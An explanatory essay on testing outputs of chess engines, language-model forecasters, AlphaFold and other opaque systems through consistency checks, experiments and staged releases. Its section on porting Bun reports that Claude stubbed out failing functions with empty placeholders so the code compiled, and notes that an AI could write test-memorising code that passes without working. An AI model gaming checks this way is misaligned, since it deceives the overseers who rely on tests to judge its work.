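Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine of superhuman strength. Its evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. They used four checks:

- Without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board should not change the evaluation.
- Swapping the two sides' pieces and the player to move should not change the evaluation for that player.
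- If a player has only one legal move, making it should not change who is winning.
- Playing the engine's own recommended move should hardly change its evaluation.

The table gives the share of positions in which the evaluations differed by more than each amount:

| Check | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
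| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapped sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare but could be serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move let White force checkmate. An amateur could see from the two numbers that something was wrong.

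Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of only three to seven. A program that kept altering positions to make the contradictions larger found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. Similarly, deliberate attacks exposed weaknesses in KataGo that ordinary games had not.

Two estimates can contradict each other even when the software has no bug. An earlier team tested Stockfish on more than 40,000 positions and found deviations on every relation it tested. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, reproduced the deviations, but found far fewer when Stockfish searched further or evaluated positions from real games. They concluded that the method was not yet effective for finding faults in Stockfish. An engine that looks only ten half-moves ahead makes a rough estimate,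 and two rough estimates of the same position can differ even if the code works as intended.

Language models are much less consistent than chess engines. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to evaluate 500 pawnless positions before and after rotating the board 180 degrees. Each model's two evaluations were within three pawns' worth of each other for at most 10.6% of the positions. The models often wrongly called the rotated positions illegal.

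Testers also have to make sure that the relation holds. In 223 of the 500 pairs, a player could still have had the right to castle in the original position but not in the rotated one, so the two were not exactly equivalent. But Hu and colleagues kept only pairs that Stockfish evaluated almost equally, so castling rights are unlikely to explain such large differences.

### Forecasts and bail decisions in 2023

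Fluri and colleagues also tested two now outdated OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They scored each contradiction from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it scored above 0.2. For an event and its opposite, for example, a contradiction was strong if the two probabilities added up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2.

| Check on forecasts | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
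| The same question in different words | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise or only fall | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Bayes' rule requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A), because both are the probability that A and B happen together. GPT-4 did much better than its predecessor on the simpler checks but only slightly better on this one. Repeating identical questions showed that chance variation in the models' answers accounted for less than 20% of the strong contradictions between rewordings.

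In law, people may disagree about the right verdict but still agree that one case is worse than another. Researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then changed the suspects' criminal records and asked again. For 78 of them, or 5%, the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one.

Another model predicted whether a case involved a human-rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact changed its verdict only when the original prediction was close to 50%. But when the researchers reworded the fact the model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" verdicts flipped, while only 7% flipped in the opposite direction. Random tests would have made this model look much more reliable than it was.

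### Does consistency predict accuracy?

A forecaster's consistency would be especially useful if it indicated how accurate the forecasts will turn out to be. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) compared consistency with accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

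Inconsistency was measured by the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against a model's forecasts. Across ten checks combined, it correlated with the Brier score at 0.62 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.49 on questions made from news articles, so less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. But this may be because better models do better at both. The models' error rates on a general-knowledge test also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38 on the same two sets of questions.

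The individual checks varied widely in how well they predicted accuracy. The rule that P(A) × P(B given A) must equal P(A and B) did best on the website questions, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71. The rule for "A or B" in the betting example did poorly, with correlations of 0.14 and −0.24. A bettor can profit from any contradiction, but some kinds are poor indicators of a forecaster's accuracy on other questions.

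These correlations compare one forecaster with another. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked whether contradictions also show which of a single model's answers to distrust. He tested seven recent models on problems with exact answers. In one, several sources disagree about whether a fictional textile plant will close, and one of them is a newspaper that may be careful or careless. The right answers are:

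- The plant closes: 0.307
- The newspaper is careful: 0.258
- The plant closes, if the newspaper is careful: 0.114
- The plant closes, if the newspaper is careless: 0.374

They are consistent because 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked each question in a separate conversation so that a model couldn't adjust one answer to match another. He then compared the model's direct answer to the first question with the value implied by its other three answers.

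The two values differed by only 1.5 percentage points on average for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Other models' answers contradicted each other more, and some contradictions persisted when Potash reworded the questions. In every model, answers with larger contradictions also tended to have larger errors. Direct answers with a large contradiction had two to five times the error of consistent ones.

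This is partly arithmetic, because two widely different values can't both be close to the truth. The contradiction also doesn't show which value to prefer. The direct answer was usually the worse one for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the implied value was usually worse for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Still, someone who can't check every answer could use the contradictions to decide which to examine first.

Removing contradictions doesn't necessarily remove errors. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of correcting forecasts by GPT-5.1, which could search the news. One check used sets of events where exactly one must happen, so their probabilities should add up to 1.

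| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of this rule |
|---|---|---|
| Move the forecasts to a consistent set of numbers | −2.8% | −100% |
| Have a language model correct them without extra training | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Train a model to reconcile the forecasts and the reasoning behind them | −9.3% | −86% |

The two methods that removed every violation helped accuracy the least, and one reduced it. The trained model did best, but its training rewarded accurate forecasts as well as consistent ones. When the researchers withheld the reasoning behind the forecasts, the model's improvement shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. The reasoning may help because it can reveal which of two contradictory forecasts rests on a mistake.

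### When passing is informative

A forecaster that answers 50% to every question never contradicts itself about an event and its opposite, or about two wordings of the same question. It also passes Potash's test, since 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. It fails the rule for "A and B", because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. A constant 50% fails only three of the ten checks that Paleka and colleagues used, and those three had the highest correlations with accuracy on the news questions. With so few forecasters, this could be a coincidence, but a check that a forecaster can pass by always answering 50% is clearly a poor test of knowledge.

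Passing a consistency check is informative if the false acceptance rate is low, meaning that wrong answers usually contradict each other. Wrong answers with a shared cause may agree, as they did when the route program left out the direct road, so testers should choose questions that the system is likely to get wrong in different ways. An endgame tablebase is a rare case in which passing every local test proves that all the answers are right.

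Passing a consistency check is less informative when the model has been trained on it. Andrews proposes penalising models for contradictions during training, but warns that a model can satisfy every rule and still have terrible beliefs. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove certain contradictions and found no reliable improvement on other checks or in accuracy. When Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong contradictions between its answers to opposite questions fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those between its answers to reworded ones rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

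Checks that a developer has not trained on are therefore better evidence, especially if the tester keeps them secret. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks based on questions about events up to 2028. Once the outcomes are known, researchers can see whether the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate several years ahead.

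## Testing unexplained scientific predictions by experiment

When two forecasts contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, but people often can't tell which. If the forecasts are about the physical world, an experiment can settle the question. Suppose an AI system predicts that a certain molecule stops bacteria from growing, and nobody can follow its reasoning. A technician can still test the prediction by adding the molecule to a dish of bacteria and checking the next day whether they have grown.

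The test is fair only if the system has not seen the result and its developer did not help choose the cases. A system that has seen the result can repeat it without being able to predict anything new, and a developer who chooses the cases can pick easy ones. Weather forecasts meet these conditions every day, as a later section describes for AI weather models, but in other sciences someone has to organise the test.

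### AlphaFold and the CASP competition

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. The network learned from known structures, and nobody can explain one of its predictions step by step in physical terms.

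The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has tested programs that predict protein structures every two years since 1994. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes the procedure. Laboratories tell the organisers about structures they have not yet published, and the organisers release only the proteins' sequences. Competing groups submit predicted structures, and independent assessors compare them with the measured ones. Assessors may not compete in the parts they judge (CASP, 2026).

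The usual score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. A computer lays the predicted chain over the measured one as closely as possible, then averages the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (Å) of their measured positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 Å apart. If 70% of the amino acids are within 1 Å, 88% within 2 Å, 96% within 4 Å and 98% within 8 Å, the score is 88.

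AlphaFold 2 entered in 2020, and the median score of the best predictions for single proteins rose above 90. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, report almost no further improvement between 2022 and 2024. They think most predictions for single proteins are already about as close to the measured structures as experimental error allows.

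A prediction can score high and still contain a serious error. If 95 of 100 amino acids are in exactly the right place and the other five are 15 Å away, the score is 95. The prediction would be useless to a chemist if those five formed the pocket where a drug should bind.

For the 2026 round, CASP's organisers asked laboratories for proteins whose structures AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version, predicts poorly. Lower scores than in 2024 would therefore not show that the programs had become worse. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026) reports that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, according to the centre itself. Coming first means that the team's predictions were better than its rivals', but they could still have been inaccurate.

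### Confidence scores against experimental maps

AlphaFold gives each amino acid a confidence score called pLDDT, from 0 to 100. The score estimates how well the prediction reproduces the distances between that amino acid and its neighbours. Researchers treat anything above 90 as very high confidence.

In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (2023), Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues tested these scores against X-ray crystallography. Crystallographers scatter X-rays off a crystal, calculate a map of where its electrons are, and build a model of the atoms to fit the map. They deposit the model in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Since people interpret the map, a mismatch between AlphaFold's prediction and a deposited model could result from a crystallographer's mistake.

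Terwilliger and colleagues therefore compared the predictions with 102 maps calculated without the deposited models. They had used AlphaFold to help produce the maps, so any resulting bias should have favoured the predictions. The deposited models still fitted the maps much better, with an average correlation of 0.86 against 0.56 for the predictions.

They also measured how far each amino acid was from its position in the deposited model:

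| AlphaFold's confidence | Median error | Share more than 2 Å off |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Under 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein in two different crystals | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The last row shows how much measured structures differ from each other, partly because proteins are flexible. Even AlphaFold's most confident predictions differed from measured structures by about twice that amount.

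The confidence score is informative, since errors are far more common where it is low. But it is a weak filter for a sample like this one, in which 86% of the amino acids scored above 90. Based on the shares in each confidence band, about two-thirds of all errors above 2 Å were in amino acids that scored above 90.

Amino acids also have side chains, which often make contact with drugs and other molecules. About 20% of the side chains predicted with a confidence of at least 70 differed substantially from the deposited model, and 7% clearly did not fit the map. The share that did not fit was also 7% (53 of 733) for the amino acids that the original papers had discussed by name, which presumably mattered to how the protein works.

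The sample was easier to predict than human proteins in general, where only 36% of amino acids have very high confidence. AlphaFold also does not account for other molecules that may bind to a protein and change its shape. Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating its predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses" and confirming important details by experiment.

Crystallographers already test AlphaFold's predicted protein structures when they use them to interpret X-ray data. Their detectors don't record all the information needed to calculate a map of the molecule, but crystallographers can recover what is missing by starting from a similar structure. *AlphaFold two years on* describes cases in which an AlphaFold prediction worked after every model derived from the archive of known structures had failed. A badly wrong prediction would be unlikely to fit the X-ray data, so a success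 is evidence for the prediction.

Predictions can also help correct experimental results. In the 2024 round of CASP, an assessor compared predicted and measured structures with the experimental maps and suggested possible improvements to three of the measured structures.

### Newer models and unfamiliar molecules

AlphaFold 3 and similar programs, called co-folding models, predict the shape of a protein together with the molecules attached to it. In 2024 they were much less accurate at this than at predicting single proteins. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that the leading teams predicted only slightly more than half of the protein complexes to high accuracy. Almost all predictions of RNA structure were poor when no similar structure was known.

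Drug designers want to know where a small molecule sits on a protein and how strongly it binds. AlphaFold 3's median error for the position was just over 1 Å. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think a chemist would want an error below 1 Å, so about half of the predictions were good enough. The predictions of binding strength were worse. Their rank correlation with the measurements was 0.42, which means they ordered about 71% of pairs of molecules correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving the prediction groups the measured structures did not help.

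A model may correctly predict a molecule's position in a protein because it has learned how molecules bind, or because it has seen a very similar case. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*. They tested four co-folding models on 2,600 structures published after the models' training data ended. For each structure, they searched the training data for the example with the most similar binding pocket and the most similar placement of the molecule within it. The models succeeded less often when the closest example was less similar.

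Three-quarters of the test molecules had a fairly close match in the training data, so an average over all of them would mostly measure performance on familiar cases. For the most familiar ones, copying the position of the closest known molecule worked nearly as well as AlphaFold 3, although the researchers had to use the right answer to find that molecule.

Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*. They had measured hundreds of unpublished structures of molecules bound to one coronavirus protein, 489 of which were clear enough to use. AlphaFold 3 placed about 70% of the molecules within 2 Å of their measured positions, compared with 40% for DOCK3.7, a conventional program that uses approximate physics. AlphaFold 3 did about as well on molecules chemically unlike those in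 its training data.

These results are compatible because Kim and colleagues compared the molecules' chemical structures, while Škrinjar and colleagues show that chemically different molecules can sit in a pocket in nearly the same way. Up to 326 molecules bound to the same coronavirus protein were also public before the models' training data ended. The 70% success rate is therefore good evidence about new molecules in a familiar pocket, but much weaker evidence about molecules in an unfamiliar one.

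AlphaFold 3 also placed many molecules correctly while getting the protein's shape wrong. In 20 of the measured structures, a loop of the protein had swung open, and AlphaFold 3 predicted none of these openings. *Beyond rigid docking* describes a similar result from Masters and colleagues, who altered the amino acids that hold a molecule in place. AlphaFold 3 put the molecule in almost the same position even when the altered pocket was too crowded for it.

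### Halicin and the molecules nobody tested

Predictions also help researchers choose what to test. In 2020 Jonathan Stokes, James Collins and colleagues at MIT reported finding an antibiotic this way. They first tested 2,335 molecules on the bacterium *E. coli* and found that 120 inhibited its growth. They then trained a neural network on these results and used it to rank the molecules in a library of 6,111 drugs and drug candidates.

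The researchers tested 99 of the highest-ranked molecules, and 51 inhibited growth. One of them, which the team named halicin, was chemically unlike existing antibiotics, and companies had once considered it as a diabetes treatment. It killed many kinds of bacteria, including some that resist other drugs, and it cleared infections in mice. The researchers worked out only after these tests that it probably kills bacteria by disrupting the flow of protons across their membranes.

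The researchers also tested 63 of the lowest-ranked molecules, and only two inhibited *E. coli*. This comparison shows that the ranking contained real information. Without it, a sceptic could suspect that half of the library would have inhibited the bacterium.

Neither result shows how many antibiotics are among the thousands of molecules in between. The 99 were the molecules the network ranked highest, so fewer than half of the rest should be expected to work. The 51 hits also don't show what share of the library's antibiotics the network found. It could have found nearly all of them, or only those that resemble its training examples.

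To estimate what the network missed, researchers would have to test a random sample of the molecules it rejected. If 300 random molecules all failed, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the rejected ones work. That would be reassuring for a library of 6,111 molecules, but less so for the collection of more than 107 million that the team also searched, where 1% is more than a million molecules. The team tested 23 molecules from that collection and found eight that worked.

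Kim and colleagues give the figures for three larger searches. The searches used docking, which calculates roughly how well each molecule fits a pocket in a protein:

| Target | Molecules searched | Tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmpC, a bacterial enzyme | 1.7 billion | 1,293 | 247 |
| σ₂ receptor | 490 million | 506 | 201 |
| Dopamine D4 receptor | 138 million | 541 | 205 |

The hit rates of 19%, 40% and 38% depend on what counts as a hit. A molecule that needed a concentration of 400 micromolar could count for AmpC, while the limit for D4 was 7.8 micromolar. The researchers also deliberately tested some molecules with mediocre or poor docking scores, which lowered the hit rate but made it possible to check whether the scores predicted success.

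Kim and colleagues then tested whether AlphaFold 3's confidence could separate the confirmed molecules from the failures. Given one of each at random, it ranked the confirmed molecule higher 61% of the time for AmpC, 56% for σ₂ and 46% for D4, where chance would give 50%. The docking scores did so 71% to 79% of the time, although the comparison may favour docking because docking had been used to choose most of the molecules. AlphaFold 3 was good at predicting where a molecule sits if it binds but poor at predicting whether it binds at all, so success on the first task would not have justified trusting it on the second.

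### The A-Lab's disputed materials

Many experiments produce measurements that someone has to interpret, unlike a test of whether bacteria grow. In November 2023 Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues at Berkeley reported results from the A-Lab, where robots mix and heat powders to make new materials that separate programs have predicted will be stable. The team said that in 17 days the A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted.

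The A-Lab checked its own products by X-ray diffraction. A crystalline powder scatters X-rays at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, producing a pattern of peaks. Software selected compounds that might be in the powder, calculated the peaks they should produce, and adjusted the selection until the calculated peaks matched the measured ones.

In 2024, Leslie Schoop of Princeton, Robert Palgrave of University College London and their colleagues reviewed the claimed successes and concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. They found that the automated analysis was unreliable and that many of the matches were poor. They also thought about two-thirds of the products were probably known materials in which different atoms are mixed at random.

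Suppose a program predicts a new crystal in which magnesium and nickel atoms each have their own fixed positions. Robots combine the right ingredients, but the two metals end up sharing the same positions at random, as they do in a known material. The ordered crystal should produce some extra peaks in its diffraction pattern. If the software that analyzes the pattern ignores the absence of these peaks, it will report that the robots have made the new crystal.

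Ceder's team conceded that a person could analyse the measurements better, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do. The critics argued that the X-ray peaks did not support the team's claims, though nobody disputed that the robots had made powders or that the detector had recorded the peaks.

The predictions and the analysis also both neglected disorder, so the experiment was less independent of the predictions than it appeared, much like a tablebase checker that shares code with the generator. Outside specialists would probably have caught the problem if they had examined the raw X-ray patterns before publication.

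### Drugs without a known mechanism

Doctors have long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but John Vane did not discover how it relieves pain until 1971. Carter cites the diabetes drug metformin, which people have taken for over 70 years although scientists still don't fully understand how it works.

A randomised trial can show that such a drug works. Researchers decide by chance who receives the drug and who receives a placebo, so the two groups should be alike in every other respect, including ones nobody has thought of. If the group given the drug then does much better, the drug is the likely cause.

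Scientists are still unsure why lithium works against recurring mania and depression. In 1970 Poul Christian Baastrup, Mogens Schou and colleagues published a trial with 84 patients who were already taking it for these conditions. They secretly switched 39 of them to a placebo. Within five months 21 of the 39 had relapsed, but none of the 45 who stayed on lithium had. If lithium made no difference, a random split would put all 21 relapses in the placebo group only about once in 500 million trials.

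Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, used this history in his 2019 article "Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions". Some critics had argued that doctors should not rely on AI systems whose reasoning nobody can explain, even when those systems are more accurate than explainable ones. London replied that medicine does not hold its other tools to this standard. For example, doctors prescribe lithium because trials show that it works. He also argued that theories about the causes of disease are often incomplete or wrong, so an explanation can give doctors unjustified confidence. In his view, doctors should ask for evidence that a system is accurate at a specific task and use it only for that task.

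A trial of heart drugs supports London's point about theories. After a heart attack, people with irregular extra heartbeats are more likely to die, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those beats. Many doctors prescribed the drugs, expecting that suppressing the beats would prevent deaths. A randomised trial published in 1991 found that 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

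The analogy between drugs and AI systems is imperfect. Every patient in the lithium trial received the same substance, while an AI system may give each patient different advice. A trial of the system therefore tests how reliable its advice is on average and doesn't confirm any single piece of it. A developer can also update the system after the trial, and the new version may behave differently. A later section discusses reliabilism, a philosophical theory about whether reliability is enough to justify belief.

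### Knowing where a result will stop holding

The main objection to London's argument is that people who know how a treatment works can predict where it will fail. Penicillin stops bacteria from building their cell walls. Viruses have no cell walls, so a doctor who knows this can tell without a trial that penicillin won't cure flu. Knowing only that penicillin had cured a thousand patients wouldn't be enough to predict this.

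In the 1990s, researchers trained an AI system on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. Fewer of them died because hospitals had recognised the danger to them and treated them more intensively. The prediction was accurate as long as hospitals continued to do this. If hospitals had used the system to decide who could safely go home, patients with asthma might have died.

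London replies that doctors should test a system in the way they intend to use it. A trial that compared patients sent home on the system's advice with patients under normal care could have revealed the problem, even if nobody understood the cause. Knowing how a treatment works doesn't always reveal its limits either, as the heart drugs showed.

Experiments can check a prediction under the conditions tested, but nobody can test every condition. For a medical treatment, ten yes-or-no differences between patients, such as whether they are pregnant or have kidney disease, give 1,024 combinations. Researchers have to decide which differences are likely to matter, which requires some idea of how the treatment works.

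The same is true of tests of AlphaFold 3. Škrinjar and colleagues sorted the test cases by similarity to the training data, which let them show where the model's predictions become unreliable without explaining any of them. But first they had to choose a measure of similarity. A common method counts two proteins as different if less than 40% of their amino acid sequences match, and they found that this method missed many pairs with the same fold and binding pocket. They knew to compare pockets because they already understood something about how molecules bind.

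## Testing designs and code whose workings engineers cannot follow

Engineers normally specify what a product must do before anyone designs it, and they can use the same specification to decide what to test. If an antenna has to send a certain signal strength in certain directions, a technician can measure the signal in those directions and accept or reject the antenna. The technician doesn't have to know why the antenna has its shape, or whether a person or a program designed it.

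### The ST5 antenna

In March 2006 NASA launched three small satellites for its Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission. Each carried an antenna that looked like a bent paper clip. An evolutionary algorithm had designed it by starting with random shapes, scoring them in a simulation, making altered copies of the best ones and repeating this many times.

The original requirements included these:

| Property | Requirement |
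|---|---|
| Frequencies | Transmits at 8,470 MHz, receives at 7,209 MHz |
| Power reflected back at the transmitting frequency | Under about 0.8% |
| Power reflected back at the receiving frequency | Under about 4% |
| Signal between 40° and 80° from the antenna's axis | At least as strong as if the power were spread evenly in all directions |
| Size | At most 15.24 cm high and 15.24 cm wide |
| Mass | At most 165 grams |

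*Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, by Hornby, Lohn and Linden, describes a program that looked for antenna designs that would still work if someone bent the wire slightly wrong. The program made small random changes to each design and counted the worse score.

The team built the best antenna from each of two versions of the algorithm. Hornby, Lohn and Linden report that both outperformed the mission contractor's hand-designed antenna. On a mock-up of the satellite, a pair of evolved antennas reached an efficiency of 93%, compared with 38% for a pair of the contractor's.

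NASA then moved the mission to a much lower orbit, where the satellites also needed to send a signal within 40° of the antenna's axis. This made the evolved antenna unsuitable, although it had met every earlier requirement. It had four identical arms, a quarter turn apart. A radio wave travelling along the axis needs an electric field that points sideways, but a shape that looks the same after every quarter turn favours no sideways direction, so the arms' signals cancel out along the axis.

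The team mostly just changed how the program scored designs. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, by Lohn, Hornby and Linden, reports that the team designed, built and tested two new antennas within a month. One of these flew and became the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

### A circuit that worked on one chip

In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used a program to evolve a circuit on a physical chip instead of in a simulation. The chip was reconfigurable, so engineers could change the functions and connections of its many small cells by loading new data. Thompson wanted a circuit that would give one steady voltage for a 1 kHz tone and another for a 10 kHz tone. The program could use 100 cells but no clock, which engineers would normally use to time the tones. It loaded each candidate circuit onto the chip and scored how well the circuit distinguished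 the tones.

After several thousand generations, the circuit did this almost perfectly. Fewer than 40 of the 100 cells mattered. Some of those had no wired path to the output, but the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them at a fixed value. They probably affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic fields. Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later explained only part of the mechanism.

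The circuit performed worse when Thompson loaded it onto a different area of the same chip. It worked reliably across the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved, and deteriorated outside that range.

Both the antenna and the circuit passed their tests. The antenna's performance depended on the shape of a wire, which engineers could copy, and they had deliberately tested imperfect copies. Thompson's circuit depended partly on the physical details of one chip, and his original test used only that chip. He and Layzell later evolved circuits on several chips at different temperatures and got one that worked across a much wider range of conditions.

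Engineers can test a design under different conditions, such as a range of temperatures, only if someone thinks of those conditions. Before a space launch, they usually shake equipment, heat it, cool it and put it in a vacuum, because these conditions have broken ordinary equipment before. A design that works in an unfamiliar way may fail under conditions that nobody has thought to test.

### AI-designed chips and gravitational-wave detectors

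In a 2024 paper in *Nature Communications*, Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and their colleagues described an AI method for designing parts of radio chips. These parts are metal patterns that guide high-frequency signals, and engineers usually build them from a few familiar shapes. The AI method instead divides the area into a grid of tiny squares and fills some of them with metal. Even a 20-by-20 grid allows 2⁴⁰⁰ patterns, so the researchers trained a neural network to predict quickly how a pattern would behave and used it to search for one that met the specification.

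The AI's designs look random. Sengupta said that humans "cannot really understand them, but they can work better". The team also had a broadband amplifier manufactured and measured it, so the evidence for this method includes a physical test as well as simulations. Sengupta's group warned that the AI also produces faulty designs, which human engineers have to catch.

Gravitational-wave detectors are much harder to build and test. They measure tiny changes in the distance between mirrors several kilometres apart. In 2025 Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published designs found by a program that searched through arrangements of lasers and mirrors. In simulations, the best designs could observe up to 50 times the volume of space that a planned human design could. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so they could detect the same event from up to about 3.7 times as far away.

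Nobody has built any of these detectors. After months, the researchers came to understand some of the ideas behind them. One design sends the light around an extra ring several kilometres long before measuring it. They recognised this as a method Russian theorists had proposed decades earlier for reducing quantum noise.

A program that searches for the highest score will also find designs that exploit mistakes in the simulation. A physicist who understands why a design should work has a reason to believe that its score doesn't come from such a mistake. That understanding matters much more for a detector that would be very expensive to build than for a wire antenna that a technician can test in an afternoon.

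### Porting Bun

A program can be too large to review even if engineers can understand every line. Bun is a free program that runs JavaScript software. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), its creator, Jarred Sumner, describes using AI to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. This isn't an independent account, because Anthropic owns Bun, employs Sumner, and made the model he used, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

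Bun often crashed or wasted memory because its programmers had made mistakes in releasing memory. In Zig, programmers have to write most of the clean-up instructions themselves. Rust inserts many of them automatically, and its compiler rejects many of the remaining mistakes. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner estimated that three engineers would need a year to translate them into Rust.

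Claude took 11 days, with up to about 64 copies working at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong. These reviewers saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude began putting empty placeholders in place of functions that caused errors. The compiler accepted these, so he had to change the instructions.

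To be accepted, the translation had to pass a large suite of automated tests. The tests were written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, rather than Zig, so they could run on both versions of Bun. On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests containing about 1.39 million individual checks. Sumner merged the new code, more than a million added lines, once every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor that Bun tests. He says he read a lot of the code himself and that nobody skipped or deleted any tests.

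### Faults the tests missed

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, which are things that had worked in the old version but broke in the new one. The team had fixed them all. They included these:

- Zig always runs the code inside an `assert` check, but Rust removes a `debug_assert!` check from released versions. One such check contained an instruction that Bun needed. Bun worked in the version for developers but failed to update some web pages in the released version.
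- Bun keeps a list of long file names. The old version had room for 8.4 million, but Claude had left a placeholder value that reduced the limit to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded this and crashed.
- The old version ignored a leftover byte at the end of certain text files. The new one crashed.
- A menu printed the name of the package `oxfmt` as `oxfmtr`.

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, objected in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that these tests had failed to catch the bugs in the old code, and he asked why anyone should trust them to catch the bugs in a million new lines.

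He is right that passing the tests couldn't show the new code was free of bugs, and the 19 regressions support him. But Sumner only needed the new version to be better than the old one. Rust's compiler can catch memory mistakes that the tests miss, except in sections marked `unsafe`, which make up about 4% of the new code. Sumner counts 128 bugs in the old version that do not occur in the new one. Comparing 128 with 19 is a little unfair, because people had spent years finding bugs in the old version and only two months in the new one.

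A program can also pass a fixed set of tests by accident or by cheating. If engineers test a sorting program on three lists, a program that stores the answers for those lists passes without being able to sort anything. An AI system that keeps revising its code until it passes might write such a program.

### Random tests and the old program

Random testing makes this kind of cheating much harder, because nobody knows the inputs in advance. The Bun team now feeds random text to every part of the program that reads code or data files. After 100 billion runs, this had led to about 15 fixes. Random testing is best at finding crashes, which a tester can recognise without any other information. Finding wrong answers requires something to compare them with.

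When a program has been translated, testers can give the old and new versions the same input and investigate any difference, much as Csmith's developers did with different compilers. The database company Prisma describes a simple comparison of this kind, using a script that had exposed a memory leak in Bun. The old version's memory use passed 900 megabytes after about 96 repetitions, and in a longer run it kept growing until the system stopped the program. An early Rust version completed 4,096 repetitions and never used more than about 118 megabytes.

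This comparison can't reveal mistakes that Claude copied from the Zig code, such as one that made Bun read one item past the end of a list.

Tests from another source can help catch errors that a team's own tests miss. Bun is meant to behave like Node.js, an older program for running JavaScript. *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team has added 1,517 of Node.js's tests to those it runs after every change. Node.js's developers wrote these tests for their own program, so the tests are less likely to miss the same errors the Bun team would overlook.

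### Releasing the code in stages

Users encounter conditions that no tester has thought of. If a fault occurs in one of every 100,000 sessions, 1,000 test sessions have a 99% chance of missing it. A million sessions by early users should produce it about ten times. If only a small share of users have the new version, the fault also does less damage before someone reports it.

Sumner first offered the Rust version to volunteers. Anthropic included it in Claude Code, its programming tool, from 17 June. Willison confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy of Claude Code. The first stable release of the Rust version came on 20 August, three months after Sumner merged the code.

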